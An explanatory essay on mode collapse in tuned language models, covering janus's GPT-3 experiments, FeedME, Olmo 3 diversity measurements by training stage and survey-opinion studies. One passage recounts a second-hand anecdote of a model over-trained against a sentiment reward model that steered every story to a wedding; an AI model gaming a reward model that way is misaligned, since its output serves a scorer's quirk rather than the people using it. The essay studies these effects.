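
In 2022, OpenAI let paying users query some of its GPT-3 base models and the tuned models made from them, and see the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. janus, then at the AI safety startup Conjecture, used this access to compare the base and tuned models. The resulting essay, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models, although it attributed the collapse to the wrong training method.

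| Model | How OpenAI made it |
|---|---|
| davinci | The original GPT-3 base model |
| code-davinci-002 | A later base model with more pretraining |
| text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 after fine-tuning on written demonstrations and highly rated samples |
| text-davinci-003 | code-davinci-002 after post-training that included RLHF |

When janus wrote the essay, OpenAI had not published most of this. janus believed that text-davinci-002 came from RLHF, and mostly compared it with davinci.

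### Bugs, a lawyer and the number 97

janus repeatedly asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the setting that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The answers were almost the same each time and began by explaining that the question had no one answer. Many tokens had a probability above 99%, while davinci's replies went off in all directions. The example was somewhat less extreme than it looked, though. A reader who reran the bare question found that the evasive opening had a probability of about 36%, and that about half the time the model simply said yes. Asking for a clear and concise reply produced a straight answer more than 95% of the time.

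janus first suspected that the fine-tuning data contained many tactful replies to controversial questions, and that the model had applied the pattern too widely. A stranger case made this seem insufficient. janus asked for a "greentext", a terse story format from the forum 4chan, about a lawyer for LaMDA, a Google chatbot that one of the company's engineers had claimed was sentient. The narrator kept walking out just as the story got going. The training data probably contained nothing similar, so janus inferred that the narrowing had spread to unfamiliar kinds of text. But other researchers at Conjecture later tried the prompt on davinci, as they describe in *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023), and the narrator left in six of ten stories. They sampled at temperature 0.3, which makes any model more repetitive, so this wasn't quite a fair comparison. Still, the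 walkouts are poor evidence about tuning if a base model produces them too.

When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Its favourite usually remained 97 after small changes to the wording, but an entirely different prompt could produce another favourite, often 33 or 42, with a probability anywhere from 10% to 70%. *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, an earlier account on Astral Codex Ten, shows a prompt for which the favourite was 63, at 36%.

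People are also bad at choosing random numbers, so a lopsided answer might be a good prediction of what a person would say. To rule this out, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die, and text-davinci-002 favoured the highest number. Making the prompt look like a session in the Python programming language did help, and text-davinci-002 then spread its numbers more evenly than davinci did. Putting the same code inside a chat worked much less well. The model could therefore still produce a fairly even spread, but it rarely did so when answering a question.

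janus also changed the text of the bugs answer partway through and let the model continue, always taking the likeliest token. After most changes, the answer made sense of the new words and then drifted back to its usual ending, which left each individual to decide whether bugs are real. In one test janus inserted a sentence about people who naively mistake shadows for substance, and the final sentence still came out word for word the same. One altered answer did escape and concluded that bugs are probably real. janus called these recurring endings attractors and had found none in the base model, even at low temperatures.

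### Why a higher temperature did not restore variety

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales them to sum to one. If tuning had squared all the base model's next-token probabilities and rescaled them, sampling at a temperature of 2 would undo the change exactly. Some readers thought something like this had happened.

janus tried higher temperatures. At 1.4 the answers to the bugs question barely changed. At 1.9 they fell apart into word salad, but until a nonsense token derailed them they still mostly followed the old template. A calculation with invented numbers gives the same pattern. Let the favourite token have a probability of 99%, let ten sensible alternatives share almost all of the last 1%, and let 50,000 other tokens share 0.001%.

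| Temperature | Favourite | Ten sensible alternatives | All other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 1.4 | 93% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 1.9 | 60% | 16% | 24% |

At a temperature of 1.9, the favourite is still well ahead, but about one token in four is nonsense, and a few of those make a sentence incoherent. No setting brings out the sensible alternatives without the nonsense, because nonsense tokens far outnumber them. *Generative AI mode collapse* even calls the temperature setting useless after this kind of training.

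One could instead delete the favourite and sample from the rest. janus saw that this could not work in general, since the favourite is sometimes the only sensible token, such as the second half of a word. Deletion looks safer for random numbers, though a later experiment suggests another favourite may take over. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a tuned model that chose 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

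Changing the temperature does not reverse the collapse, which is evidence that tuning does not sharpen every next-token choice by the same amount. The result is still consistent with other kinds of sharpening. The formula in the previous section, for example, sharpens the raters' preferences over whole answers, and no single temperature for individual tokens would normally reverse that.

### The wrong training method

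Later in November 2022, janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, because several credible sources had said that OpenAI did not use RLHF to train text-davinci-002. The essay's original title had ended "due to RLHF", and janus had been attributing the model's oddities to RLHF for months in discussions with dozens of people, none of whom objected. OpenAI had said in a side note that it trained its deployed models on the same human feedback data using a "similar but slightly different" method.

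OpenAI soon described that method, which it called FeedME, as supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. A commenter on the correction had asked Jan Leike of OpenAI which models wrote those outputs. Leike answered that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few samples from base models. If some of those earlier models had been trained with RLHF and had favourite answers of their own, fine-tuning may have copied those answers, and RLHF would be indirectly responsible after all. But Leike did not specify how OpenAI had trained the earlier models.

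FeedME is also hard to classify as either imitation or preference training. Keeping only top-rated outputs in effect multiplies each answer's probability by its chance of a top rating. Suppose two answers start out equally likely, and raters give one top marks 60% of the time and the other 40%. A model that learns to match the surviving samples will give the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%. If its outputs go through the same filter to train the next model, the odds grow by another factor of 1.5, and after five rounds the model gives the favoured answer 88% of the time. Repeated filtering can therefore exaggerate a mild preference much as a small β does.

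None of this obviously explains 97. A rater who sees a single number cannot tell whether the model chose it at random, so the filter should favour neither 97 nor 42. Perhaps a few examples in the fine-tuning data contained 97. janus thought it unlikely that training had directly rewarded the number, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

### The Conjecture reply and the wedding parties

OpenAI then released text-davinci-003, which did go through RLHF and so allowed a more direct test. The Conjecture reply reports that the preference for 97 did not appear in this model. The researchers also measured entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token, at the point where the number should come. They used two of janus's prompts and two new ones that imitated a Python session and a command line, and no model consistently had the highest entropy. They suggested that the KL penalty had kept the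 RLHF model close to its starting point, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

That explanation works only if the penalty was fairly strong, because with a small β even the ideal solution is nearly collapsed. The measurements were also limited, since OpenAI's interface showed only the likeliest tokens and the researchers had to put bounds on the rest. They added counterevidence from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which appeared after they had written the post and showed RLHF making a model overconfident. Their result refutes the idea that RLHF always produces the 97 effect, but it is much weaker evidence that RLHF leaves variety intact.

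One commenter found the reply hard to reconcile with their experience of the models' poetry. Over an evening of Japanese waka verse, text-davinci-003 produced no usable poems, because they all had the sentiment of greeting cards. text-davinci-002 had varied its topics and even its verse forms without trouble. This was one person's impression, but it puts the two models in the opposite order from the number test. The commenter suspected that next-token entropy was the wrong measure, and compared the situation to a grandmaster playing a weak opponent, who may have many good moves at every turn that all lead to the same result.

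The commenter's main example was an anecdote that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, had told janus. OpenAI had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Whatever fiction the model received as a prompt, it steered the story to a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model wrote a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. Christiano thought the sentiment predictor was probably a weak one that scored weddings with more confidence than other happy events. If so, the weddings came from a quirk of the reward model, and we can't infer from them what the raters or the base model valued. The anecdote is second-hand and was published without data, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

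A model's stories can all start ending the same way with little change in its average next-token entropy. Suppose a story has 300 tokens with an average uncertainty of 2 bits each, or 600 bits in total. If the base model chooses evenly among 64 kinds of ending, that choice accounts for 6 of those bits. If training then makes every ending a wedding but leaves the wording as free as before, the average falls from 2 bits per token to 1.98. Readers would notice the weddings, but the change would barely show on a graph of next-token entropy.

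Comparing the meanings of whole samples would be more informative. One way to do this is with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. One of the Conjecture researchers said he had tried this with OpenAI's embedding model and given up, because it placed similar completions far apart. So a measure of theme needs to be checked against human judgement before anyone relies on it.

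### Did 97 come from the base model?

janus's most interesting claim for the question of where values come from was that text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers seemed uncorrelated with davinci's. If so, tuning had done more than strengthen an existing preference. But as commenters pointed out under the Conjecture reply, davinci was the wrong model to compare, because OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002.

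janus had partly anticipated this. A footnote in *Mysteries of mode collapse* says that code-davinci-002 was the likelier parent, that its number predictions were usually very similar to davinci's, and that they too looked uncorrelated with text-davinci-002's. The claim therefore seems to survive the change of parent, though it rests on looking at plots and not on a published correlation. There is also an exception, since 42 was often the top choice of text-davinci-002 as well as davinci's usual favourite.

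In the comments on the essay, Christiano guessed instead that much of fine-tuning teaches the model to stick with the base model's most probable answer, because that answer is the most likely to be correct or reasonable. On this view, some narrowing is even desirable. If a model is 80% sure that a claim is true, saying "probably" every time serves users better than saying "yes" 80% of the time.

The simplest version of his guess fails for the number prompt. If the base model gave 42 twice the probability of each of the other hundred numbers, raising the probabilities to the tenth power would make 42 1,024 times as likely as each of them, for a probability of 91%. Sharpening alone should therefore have made 42 the dominant answer, but text-davinci-002's most likely answer was 97.

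Another test supports his guess much more strongly, and there the choice of parent changes the conclusion completely. In *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* (2023), janus asked several models to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp". The models tend to answer with an unrelated word, probably because GPT-3 rarely saw the string in training even though it has its own token. These were the probabilities of two ways to begin that word, one leading to "disperse" and the other to "distribute", after a prompt that ended just before it.

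| Model | "dis" | "dist" |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | 0.04% | 0.003% |
| code-davinci-002 | 32% | 33% |
| text-davinci-002 | 99.99% | almost 0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.15% | 99.84% |

Each tuned model kept one of its parent's two leading answers and dropped the other. Someone who compared the tuned models only with davinci would wrongly conclude that tuning had invented the answers that both models favour. text-davinci-002 favours the answer that was very slightly less likely under its parent, which suggests that when answers are nearly tied, a small push from tuning determines which one the model favours.

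A base model asked for a random number gives a hundred answers similar probabilities. In the example above, tuning only has to make 97 a little more than twice as likely before the sharpening starts for 97 to beat 42. So the tuned model's favourite can look unrelated to the base model's ranking even if most of the change is sharpening. Something must still have caused that initial increase, but we can't find out what from the GPT-3 models.

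Open models allow a cleaner comparison because their developers publish the base and tuned versions together. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) calculated the probability of each integer directly, instead of counting sampled answers, in 15 matched pairs of base and tuned models. In all 15 pairs, the tuned model spread its probability less evenly. When one version of Google's Gemma 3 chose a number from 1 to 30, the share of probability that would have to move to make the spread even rose from 13.5% before tuning to 96.6% after, with nearly all of the tuned model's probability on 17. The comparison isn't perfect, since the base models were prompted with two worked examples and the tuned models with a chat.

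The pairs support both sides of the old argument over whether tuning sharpens a base model's preferences or adds new ones. Base models already chose the two ends of the range only 30% to 60% as often as a typical number in between, and tuned models almost never chose them, which looks like sharpening. But base models chose multiples of ten about as often as a uniform random choice would, and tuned models chose them at most 12% as often as that, so the aversion to round numbers appeared only after tuning. The models didn't all share a new favourite either. The probability of 17, for example, rose in ten pairs and fell in five.

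West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found the same loss of unpredictability in games such as rock-paper-scissors, where a predictable player loses. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) argues that SFT selects a part of what the base model can already produce, and that preference training then stays within that part. This agrees with Christiano about the range of possible answers, but it doesn't predict which number the tuned model will favour, since a base model can produce any of them. Ansari's pairs don't show whether SFT or preference training introduced the aversion to round numbers, because they include only the models from before and after post-training. Answering that requires a model whose developers also saved the intermediate versions, such as the open model Olmo 3.

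## Olmo 3, measured after every training stage

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) examined how each stage of RLHF training changes a model. Models that had gone through RLHF handled unfamiliar inputs better than models that had stopped at SFT. However, their summaries were less varied, both for the same text and across different texts. In instruction following, there was no meaningful difference in variety. Because the comparison was with SFT models, it did not measure any variety that SFT had already removed.

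### Three lines of training from one base model

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and intermediate versions of Olmo 3, which OpenAI did not do for the GPT-3 models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters each: the base model and 12 models derived from it through three lines of training.

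| Stage | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.3 million answers with written-out reasoning, from two other models | Starts from Think after SFT; 2.2 million answers without reasoning, from several sources | None |
| DPO | About 200,000 pairs | About 260,000 pairs, some judged by a GPT model | None |
| RL | Rewards that a program can check, no KL penalty | Same method as Think | Starts directly from the base model; six versions with different rewards or lengths of training |

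Think models reason in writing before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before taking measurements, so their results cover only the final answers.

Each model gave 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks. The models summarised news stories and forum posts, wrote and traced code, solved mathematics problems, answered questions that invite common misconceptions, followed instructions and wrote stories. Two more sets, PRISM and WildBench, were meant to test whether a model imposes one perspective on contested topics. PRISM is better suited to this because WildBench consists of difficult requests from real users, many of which have little to do with values.

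All the models ran at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1. The lower temperature reduced the base model's variety by about 11%, so the losses below are probably slightly understated.

### Four measures of variety

The main measure is the average distance in meaning between pairs of answers, calculated from their embeddings. It is 0 if all the answers mean the same and close to 1 if they are unrelated. The Vendi score, an effective number of different answers from 1 to 16, is calculated from the same embeddings, so agreement between the two measures isn't independent confirmation.

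Suppose a model answers the question about war 16 times, all answers on the same side are identical, and the two sides have unrelated embeddings. If eight answers reject all war and eight call some wars just, the average distance is 0.53 and the Vendi score is 2. If the split is 15 to 1, the distance falls to 0.125 and the Vendi score to about 1.3.

The other two measures cover wording and logic. One counts distinct runs of one to five tokens, corrected for length. The other uses a classifier to score whether one answer implies or contradicts another, with 0 for mutual implication, 1 for no logical relation and more than 1 for contradiction. It matches sentences by position, so two answers that make the same points in a different order may be scored as unrelated.

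None of these measures uses next-token probabilities. This matters because *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn et al., 2024) found that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions differently from the variety of whole outputs.

### How much variety each stage removed

The table lists the models in the order they were trained. For each model, it gives the average distance in meaning as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over the 15 sets of tasks.

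| Model | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 100% |
| After Think's SFT | 38% | 38% |
| After Instruct's SFT | – | 62% |
| After DPO | 34% | 39% |
| After RL | 38% | 34% |

The RL-Zero models kept 93% on average.

Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety, and reduced that loss to 38%. This round of SFT therefore restored variety, though Karouzos and colleagues report it as a 38% loss because they measure from the base model. DPO then removed another 23 percentage points in Instruct, compared with 4 in Think. The researchers attribute the difference to Think having little variety left to lose. If a model's answers are nearly all alike, the preferred and rejected answers in a pair are alike too, so comparing them provides little training signal. DPO doesn't always reduce variety. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems,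 it raised Instruct's variety by 21 points, and RL then removed 37.

On average, Think narrows at SFT and Instruct at DPO. But on the contested questions in PRISM, which matter most for values, Instruct's variety was already 65% below the base model's after SFT, and DPO removed only another 11 points. Both lines finished with 22% of the base model's variety.

The wording score and the distance in meaning often moved in opposite directions. In story writing, the wording score rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories dropped from 6.9 to 2.6. An AI judge still preferred Think's stories to the base model's 97% of the time.

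The RL-Zero result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning by itself does little harm to variety, because most of these models had learned little, and a model that has barely changed will keep its variety. The base model solved 56% of the GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with between 50% and 61% for the RL-Zero models and 93% for the final Think model. One exception is a version trained for longer on code, which solved 67% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, compared with 3% for the shorter run. Its answers there were still slightly more varied than the base model's, although its correct answers were more alike.

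### Testing the reasoning format

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing of Think's answers is in the weights and that switching off its reasoning recovers no variety. They tested whether the reasoning was making the answers alike by putting an empty reasoning section at the start of each reply, so that the model had to answer at once. On PRISM, the distance in meaning between answers rose only from 0.09 to 0.10, compared with 0.41 for the base model. On GSM8K, it stayed at 0.05 while accuracy fell by 18 points.

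The second half of that conclusion is too strong. In summaries of forum posts, the distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and in one of the two sets of news summaries it rose from 0.09 to 0.22, against 0.28 for the base model. Some of this variety is probably bad summarising, since without reasoning Think's summaries of forum posts beat the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38%. The test also puts the model in a situation it was not trained for, but the result for contested questions is fairly clear.

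### Wrong answers removed and good answers lost

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, and that loss is harmless. To separate it from a loss of good answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six sets of tasks with checkable answers, first among all the answers and then among only the correct ones. If variety falls much less among the correct answers, most of the lost variety consisted of errors.

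These are the distances in meaning for the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column divides the loss among correct answers by the loss among all answers.

| Tasks | All answers | Correct answers only | Real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
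| Basic Python problems (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Programming exercises (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Almost all the variety lost on HumanEval came from wrong programs, while on IFEval it came almost entirely from acceptable answers that the model stopped giving. For MBPP, the researchers attribute 38% of the loss to real narrowing, which doesn't fit the scores in their appendix. They may have mistakenly reported the share due to removed errors.

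The percentages make the split look more precise than it is. A problem counts towards the "correct answers only" score if the model solved it at least twice in 16 attempts. For the base model, these are presumably the easier problems, which may have fewer distinct solutions, in which case the method underestimates real narrowing. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) describes a fairer comparison that uses only questions both models answered correctly at least twice.

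PRISM has no answer key, which is a greater problem for studying values. Some of the base model's variety on PRISM is surely rambling or off-topic text that nobody would miss. But someone sorting the rest into good answers and errors would have to decide whether the pacifist's answer is an error, and the pacifist and the general disagree about that.

### How far the design separates data from method

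Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training in the same order but lost variety at different stages. This is good evidence that neither SFT nor DPO is always the stage that narrows a model. Karouzos and colleagues go further and conclude that the composition of the training data determines the collapse. They favour an explanation based on the number of data sources, since two teacher models wrote all of Think's SFT answers.

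The two lines differ in too many other ways to establish this. Instruct's SFT data had more sources, but it also had no written-out reasoning and included examples of calling software functions. Instruct started SFT from a model that had already collapsed, whereas Think started from the base model, so some of the recovery could come from retraining a collapsed model on almost any different data. The DPO stages used different preference pairs and began from different models. The RL stages used the same method but began from models with different amounts of variety. RL-Zero doesn't help much, because it drops two stages and their data at once.

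The researchers' scores show Instruct slightly less varied than Think after SFT in two of the 15 sets of tasks, IFEval and WildBench, although they say Think loses more variety at SFT in all 15.

A cleaner experiment would train the same checkpoint twice on the same prompts, once with answers from two teachers and once with answers from ten. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* comes closer to this by training the same Qwen3 models on either diverse or similar worked solutions, followed by the same reinforcement learning. It reports that the models trained on diverse solutions generalised better. The tasks were puzzles and problems, so the experiment doesn't show whether more varied teachers would preserve more varied opinions.

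The amount of SFT matters as well as its content. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares checkpoints from lighter and heavier SFT before any reinforcement learning. When SFT increased from a moderate to an excessive amount, average uncertainty per token fell from 0.184 to 0.024, while accuracy on a mathematics test rose only from 15.2% to 15.8%. Training longer on the same examples can therefore greatly reduce variety with almost no gain in accuracy.

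### SFT measured against human answers

A base model's variety may be the wrong standard for an assistant meant to represent a population. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares models with the people they are supposed to imitate. It uses the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If people split 60/40 on whether some wars are just, two of their answers match $0.6^2 + 0.4^2$ = 52% of the time. If a model splits 98/2, two of its answers match 96% of the time. The collision ratio $R$ is the model's probability divided by the people's, here 0.96/0.52, or about 1.85. A ratio above 1 means the model is too uniform, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

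Skobelev and colleagues then ask whether SFT is biased in either direction. Let $p$ be the list of people's answer probabilities, $b$ the average error in the model's probabilities over many repeated training runs, and $V$ the total variance between runs. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1 + \frac{V + \lVert b\rVert^2 + 2\,p\cdot b}{\lVert p\rVert^2}.$$

The first two terms in the numerator are never negative, so they can only push the ratio up, towards less variety. The last is negative if the model gives too little probability to popular answers, and it can outweigh them. Suppose people split 80/20, and two training runs produce models that split 70/30 and 50/50. Then $V$ = 0.02, $\lVert b\rVert^2$ = 0.08 and $2\,p\cdot b$ = −0.24, so the average ratio is 0.79 and the models are more varied than people. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two collision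 probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the people's distribution to the model's, so a model that imitates people closely enough must be about as varied as they are.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned four small models on answers to three opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a person by traits such as age, sex and education and asked for one of the listed answers. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already between 0.99 and 1.10, but a little fine-tuning made it worse, raising its ratio on the General Social Survey to as much as 2.22. After roughly 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on every survey. With the full datasets of millions of answers, they were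 within 2%.

The starting models had already been through instruction tuning, although the paper calls them base models. So the experiment shows that more SFT can undo a collapse left by earlier post-training, at least when the model picks one letter from a list. It doesn't show what the first round of SFT does to a model that has only been pretrained.

The evidence that SFT leaves real models too varied is weaker than the evidence that it can make them more human. In an experiment with artificial languages, excess variety appeared when small networks learned from random starting parameters, which is more like pretraining. In another experiment, the same four models wrote programs, and Skobelev and colleagues compared the programs' structure with that of human solutions. Both Qwen models began too varied, with ratios of 0.74 and 0.84, but these ratios cover only the outputs that were valid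 Python, which were 43% and 13.5% of the total. After fine-tuning on the full dataset, the ratios for the same problems were 0.92 and 1.00, so one model was still somewhat too varied, though less than before.

These results suggest a simple explanation for Think's large loss at SFT. Its examples came from two models that had already been post-trained, and Think may have imitated their narrow range quite accurately. One could test this by calculating the collision ratio with those models' answers as the target. A ratio near 1 would mean that SFT had copied narrowing already present in the examples.

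### Equal variety, different values

In Olmo 3, most of the narrowing on contested questions had happened by the end of SFT, before any preference training. This timing doesn't establish that the surviving opinions came from the SFT examples. Suppose SFT leaves a model that calls some wars just 95% of the time. SFT strengthened the majority view if the base model did so 60% of the time, but reversed it if the base model did so 40% of the time. In both cases the collision probability rises from 52% to about 90%, so a graph of diversity by stage would look the same.

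The survey experiment includes a real example of this limitation. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3.5-2B had almost exactly the human level of variety. Yet on a typical question in each survey, at least 32% of its probability would have had to move to different answers to match people's responses. Fine-tuning on the full datasets cut the corresponding figure to between 6% and 11% across the four models.

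The logical measure comes closer to measuring opinions because it detects contradictions. On PRISM it fell from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04 in Think and 0.95 in Instruct, so Think's answers still tended to contradict one another. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether Think retained several points of view or was incoherent. To find out which views remained, someone would have to score the answers for stance at every checkpoint, starting with the base model.

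Even then, the default answers wouldn't show whether a missing view had become rare or impossible to elicit. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that training models on one side of cultural disagreements can make the opposite side rarer in their default answers and also make them worse at taking that side when told to.

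## Narrators, opinions and perspectives after alignment

Researchers have to ask a model to answer in the voices of many different speakers, and check whether the answers differ, to find out whether training has removed a character or only stopped it from speaking by default. Early attempts often had no base model for comparison.

### Stories by requested authors

Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, asked three OpenAI models to write stories as different kinds of authors. The prompts varied the author's education, sexual orientation, ethnicity and gender, along with the audience and the type of story. Each prompt either told the model that it was such an author or asked it to write in that author's style. Each model wrote one story for each of the 1,458 prompts, for a total of 4,374.

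Literary theorists use the term "implied author" for the author a text suggests, who may be quite unlike the person who wrote it. Hamilton looked for implied authors with a topic analysis, in which a program groups texts that share vocabulary. If stories by supposedly different authors end up in the same group, asking the model to write as a different author has probably made little difference to the writing.

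Most stories from the two older models, davinci-instruct-beta and text-davinci-003, fitted no coherent topic. The topics that did appear consisted of common words such as "said" and "just". The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, produced many more recognisable topics, including "kofi, tree, village, man". These topics seemed to draw on prompts with every kind of demographic description. The names Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred regardless of who the author was meant to be. Hamilton concluded that the model was close to losing the ability to vary the implied author.

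The evidence is suggestive at best. Hamilton judged the topics by reading them, and the method doesn't separate plot from voice, since two very different authors can both write about a village. With only one story per prompt, the study also can't show how much stories by a single requested author would vary. It doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF, because text-davinci-003 had been through RLHF without the same repetition. All three models were already tuned, so we don't know how a base model would have scored.

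*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) did compare a base model with its chat version, having each version of Llama 2 invent customers one at a time. The chat version heavily favoured a few names, such as Emily and Samantha, while the base version used a much wider variety. Stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias are a later example of the same pattern, which *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) tries to trace to the training data. Both studies concern what models write when nobody has specified a character, so they show a narrow default but not what the models could write on request.

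### A divided public and a single answer

Opinion surveys offer a more direct comparison, because they record how opinions are divided within real groups of people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They measured the probability each model assigned to each answer letter, excluded refusals, and compared the resulting distribution with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups.

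Their score accounts for the order of the options. They calculate how far probability would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the people's, divide by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1. Suppose 10% of people think war is never justified, 40% rarely, 40% sometimes and 10% often. A model that always answers "rarely" scores 0.77. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.90, although that even split may reflect no information about the subject.

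These are the scores of four of the models against three political groups:

| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada (base) | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.798 |
| davinci (base) | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.734 | 0.763 | 0.767 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.721 |

Santurkar and colleagues report that OpenAI's tuned models align best with liberal, educated and wealthy people, which is true when groups are ranked within each model. But text-davinci-003 matches every group in the table less well than davinci does, with the smallest drop for liberals.

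The model text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas people disagree even within a party. The researchers therefore sharpened each group's answers until the most common one dominated, and compared the models with these sharpened answers too. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. We would expect this if training had exaggerated a majority among raters, as the formula for RLHF predicts at low β, but OpenAI never published the raters' answers.

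The base models' higher scores are harder to interpret. ada was the smallest GPT-3 model, and its first place would make sense if its answers were close to uniform. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) compares responses with both a uniform distribution and US census data, which is a good way to detect this. As with the number 97, the comparison is also limited because the study did not include code-davinci-002, the parent of both tuned models in the table. Tuning did not always have this effect, since the tuned model from another developer, AI21 Labs, behaved much like that company's base models.

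Santurkar and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They described the group through an earlier survey answer, a short biography or an instruction to pretend, and kept whichever worked best on each question. Even with this generous rule, the gains were modest. Most models matched all the groups somewhat better, so the gaps between groups remained. After steering, text-davinci-002, a tuned model, had the smallest gap, and only ada did not generally improve. The experiment therefore doesn't suggest that tuning in general makes models harder to steer, but it can't rule this out because the models differed in size, parent and training.

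### Training a model towards one side

Isolating the effect of training requires taking a model that can argue both sides, training it towards one and continuing to ask for the other, as Dierking and colleagues did. They use *default collapse* to mean that a model's answers concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any, and *in-context steerability* to mean the model's ability to adopt a perspective faithfully when explicitly prompted to. A model can have default collapse without poor steerability, or the reverse.

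The researchers used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover six contrasts from the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede:

- deferring to authority or questioning it
- putting the individual or the group first
- planning ahead or tolerating uncertainty
- valuing achievement or care and quality of life
- looking to the long or the short term
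- indulging desires or restraining them

For each contrast, they trained one copy of a model towards each side, for a total of twelve runs per model. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They call the starting models "base", but at least GPT-4.1 mini had already been post-trained. All tests used new questions, more than half of them about work and family, which they had left out of training.

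The steerability test is strict. A model passes on a question only if it picks the first answer when told to take the first side and the second when told to take the other. A separate recognition test gives the model a description of one side and asks which answer expresses it, and again the model must be right for both sides. These are the average results for Llama-3.1:

| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After extra recognition training |
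|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The first row is 50% by design, because each contrast has one run in each direction. Most of the default collapse happened within a small part of the first pass through the data. Steerability took longer to fall. In the five contrasts where the starting model clearly leaned one way, steerability fell faster when training pushed against that leaning.

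With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely to one side at every setting, but with a strong KL penalty the model could usually still take the other side when instructed. It could follow both instructions on more than 80% of questions at a penalty weight of 2, compared with fewer than 25% at a weight of 0.05.

The RLHF runs also varied in how much the preference labels agreed. At a very low penalty weight of 0.001, default collapse was 92% with unanimous labels and 93% when the researchers reversed a random quarter of them. The reward models had learned the majority's rule and applied it to almost every question, so the minority's labels had almost no effect on the rewards used to train the language model. When the labels were split 55/45, the reward models performed close to chance and the collapse was 70%.

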